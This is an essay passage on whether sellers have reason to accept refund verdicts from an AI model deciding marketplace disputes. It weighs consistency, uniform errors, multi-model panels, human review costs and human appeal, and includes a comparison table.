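Human decision-makers are often not very accountable either. Courts generally protect judges and arbitrators from lawsuits over honest mistakes, and users seldom learn the name of the moderator who removed their post. A company using a model could do better by naming the team responsible for the model's instructions, recording every change to them, and compensating everyone affected by a faulty instruction. A losing seller would gain more from these commitments than from an unknown employee's approval. Without them, the seller has only the company's word that someone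 is responsible.

### One model and a million disputes

A model that decides every refund claim on a marketplace will usually treat similar cases more consistently than a thousand employees would. This gives losers some reason to accept its verdicts, because a strict rule is easier to accept when everyone else has to follow it too.

Errors also become uniform when one model decides every claim. Suppose 1,000 employees each decide 1,000 claims under a new packing rule. Each has a 5 percent chance of misreading the rule, and anyone who misreads it gets every claim wrong. About 50 employees will misread it and wrongly decide about 50,000 of the million claims. A single model with the same 5 percent chance would also make 50,000 errors on average, but the actual number would be either zero or a million.

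A uniform error is easier to correct once someone finds it. The marketplace can change one sentence in the prompt and rerun the affected claims, but with human deciders it would have to identify and retrain the 50 employees. However, individual sellers see only their own verdicts, so a small bias towards buyers may never become obvious. A shop that sells 500 lamps a year would lose for the same bad reason every time, with no chance of a different decider.

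Wolters Kluwer's contributors propose deciding each case with a panel of different models, so that their leanings average out. The contributors run Kleros, a dispute service that uses panels of human jurors, so they have a commercial interest in panels. Their proposal works if the models make different mistakes. If three models each err in 10 percent of cases, independently, the majority would be wrong in 2.8 percent. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would still be wrong in 10 percent. For models trained on similar text, the panel's error rate is probably between those two figures.

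Careful human review is expensive. Reviewing a million claims at half an hour each would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 full-time employees. At 40 dollars an hour, that would cost 20 million dollars, a tenth of the amount in dispute if every claim were worth 200 dollars. A large marketplace could probably afford this, but a small one with the same costs per claim might stop hearing small claims. Cheaper human review tends to be worse. Blackwell describes moderation at this scale as opaque and inconsistent.

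For many small claims, the alternative to an automated judge is no decision. Chen and colleagues noted in 2022 that automated judges could allow more people to have their cases decided. A buyer with no other way to recover 200 dollars has good reason to prefer even an imperfect model. But without a decision the seller keeps the money, so a seller who has just lost won't be persuaded that the model is better than nothing.

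### The seller's reasons to pay

Suppose the marketplace's guarantee requires sellers to prove safe delivery. The lamp's seller has no packing photograph, loses the claim and has to refund 200 dollars. The table compares the seller's reasons to accept that verdict from three kinds of decider:

| Ground | Employee alone | Model alone | Model, then a person on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Weak: standard terms | Weak: standard terms, and the marketplace picks the model | Somewhat stronger, if the appeal is free and easy to find |
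| Accuracy | Depends on who gets the case and how long they spend | Testable on staged cases, but errors are uniform | Better, if the reviewer catches errors |
| Reasons | Often a template | Specific, but may not reflect the real cause | Specific, with an answer to the seller's objections |
| Accountability | An employee and the marketplace | The marketplace only | The reviewer for the appeal, the marketplace for the model |

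An employee who reads the file and writes a proper answer would give the seller good reasons to accept the verdict on every ground except consent. But on a claim this small, an employee is more likely to spend a few minutes and send a template reply. The model alone would probably give a better explanation, and the marketplace could test the model more thoroughly than it could test each employee. But if the model misread the buyer's photograph, the seller would have no one to report the mistake to.

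The appeal lets the seller take an objection to a human reviewer, and lets the marketplace spend its reviewers' time on disputed verdicts. It is probably the best of the three for a 200-dollar lamp, if the reviewer reads the file, considers new evidence and can reverse the verdict. The marketplace could provide evidence of this by publishing how many planted errors its reviewers catch. The seller would then have a fairly good reason to pay the 200 dollars, even while believing that the buyer dropped the lamp. If the reviewer only clicks "confirm", the seller has no more reason to accept the verdict than if the model had decided alone.
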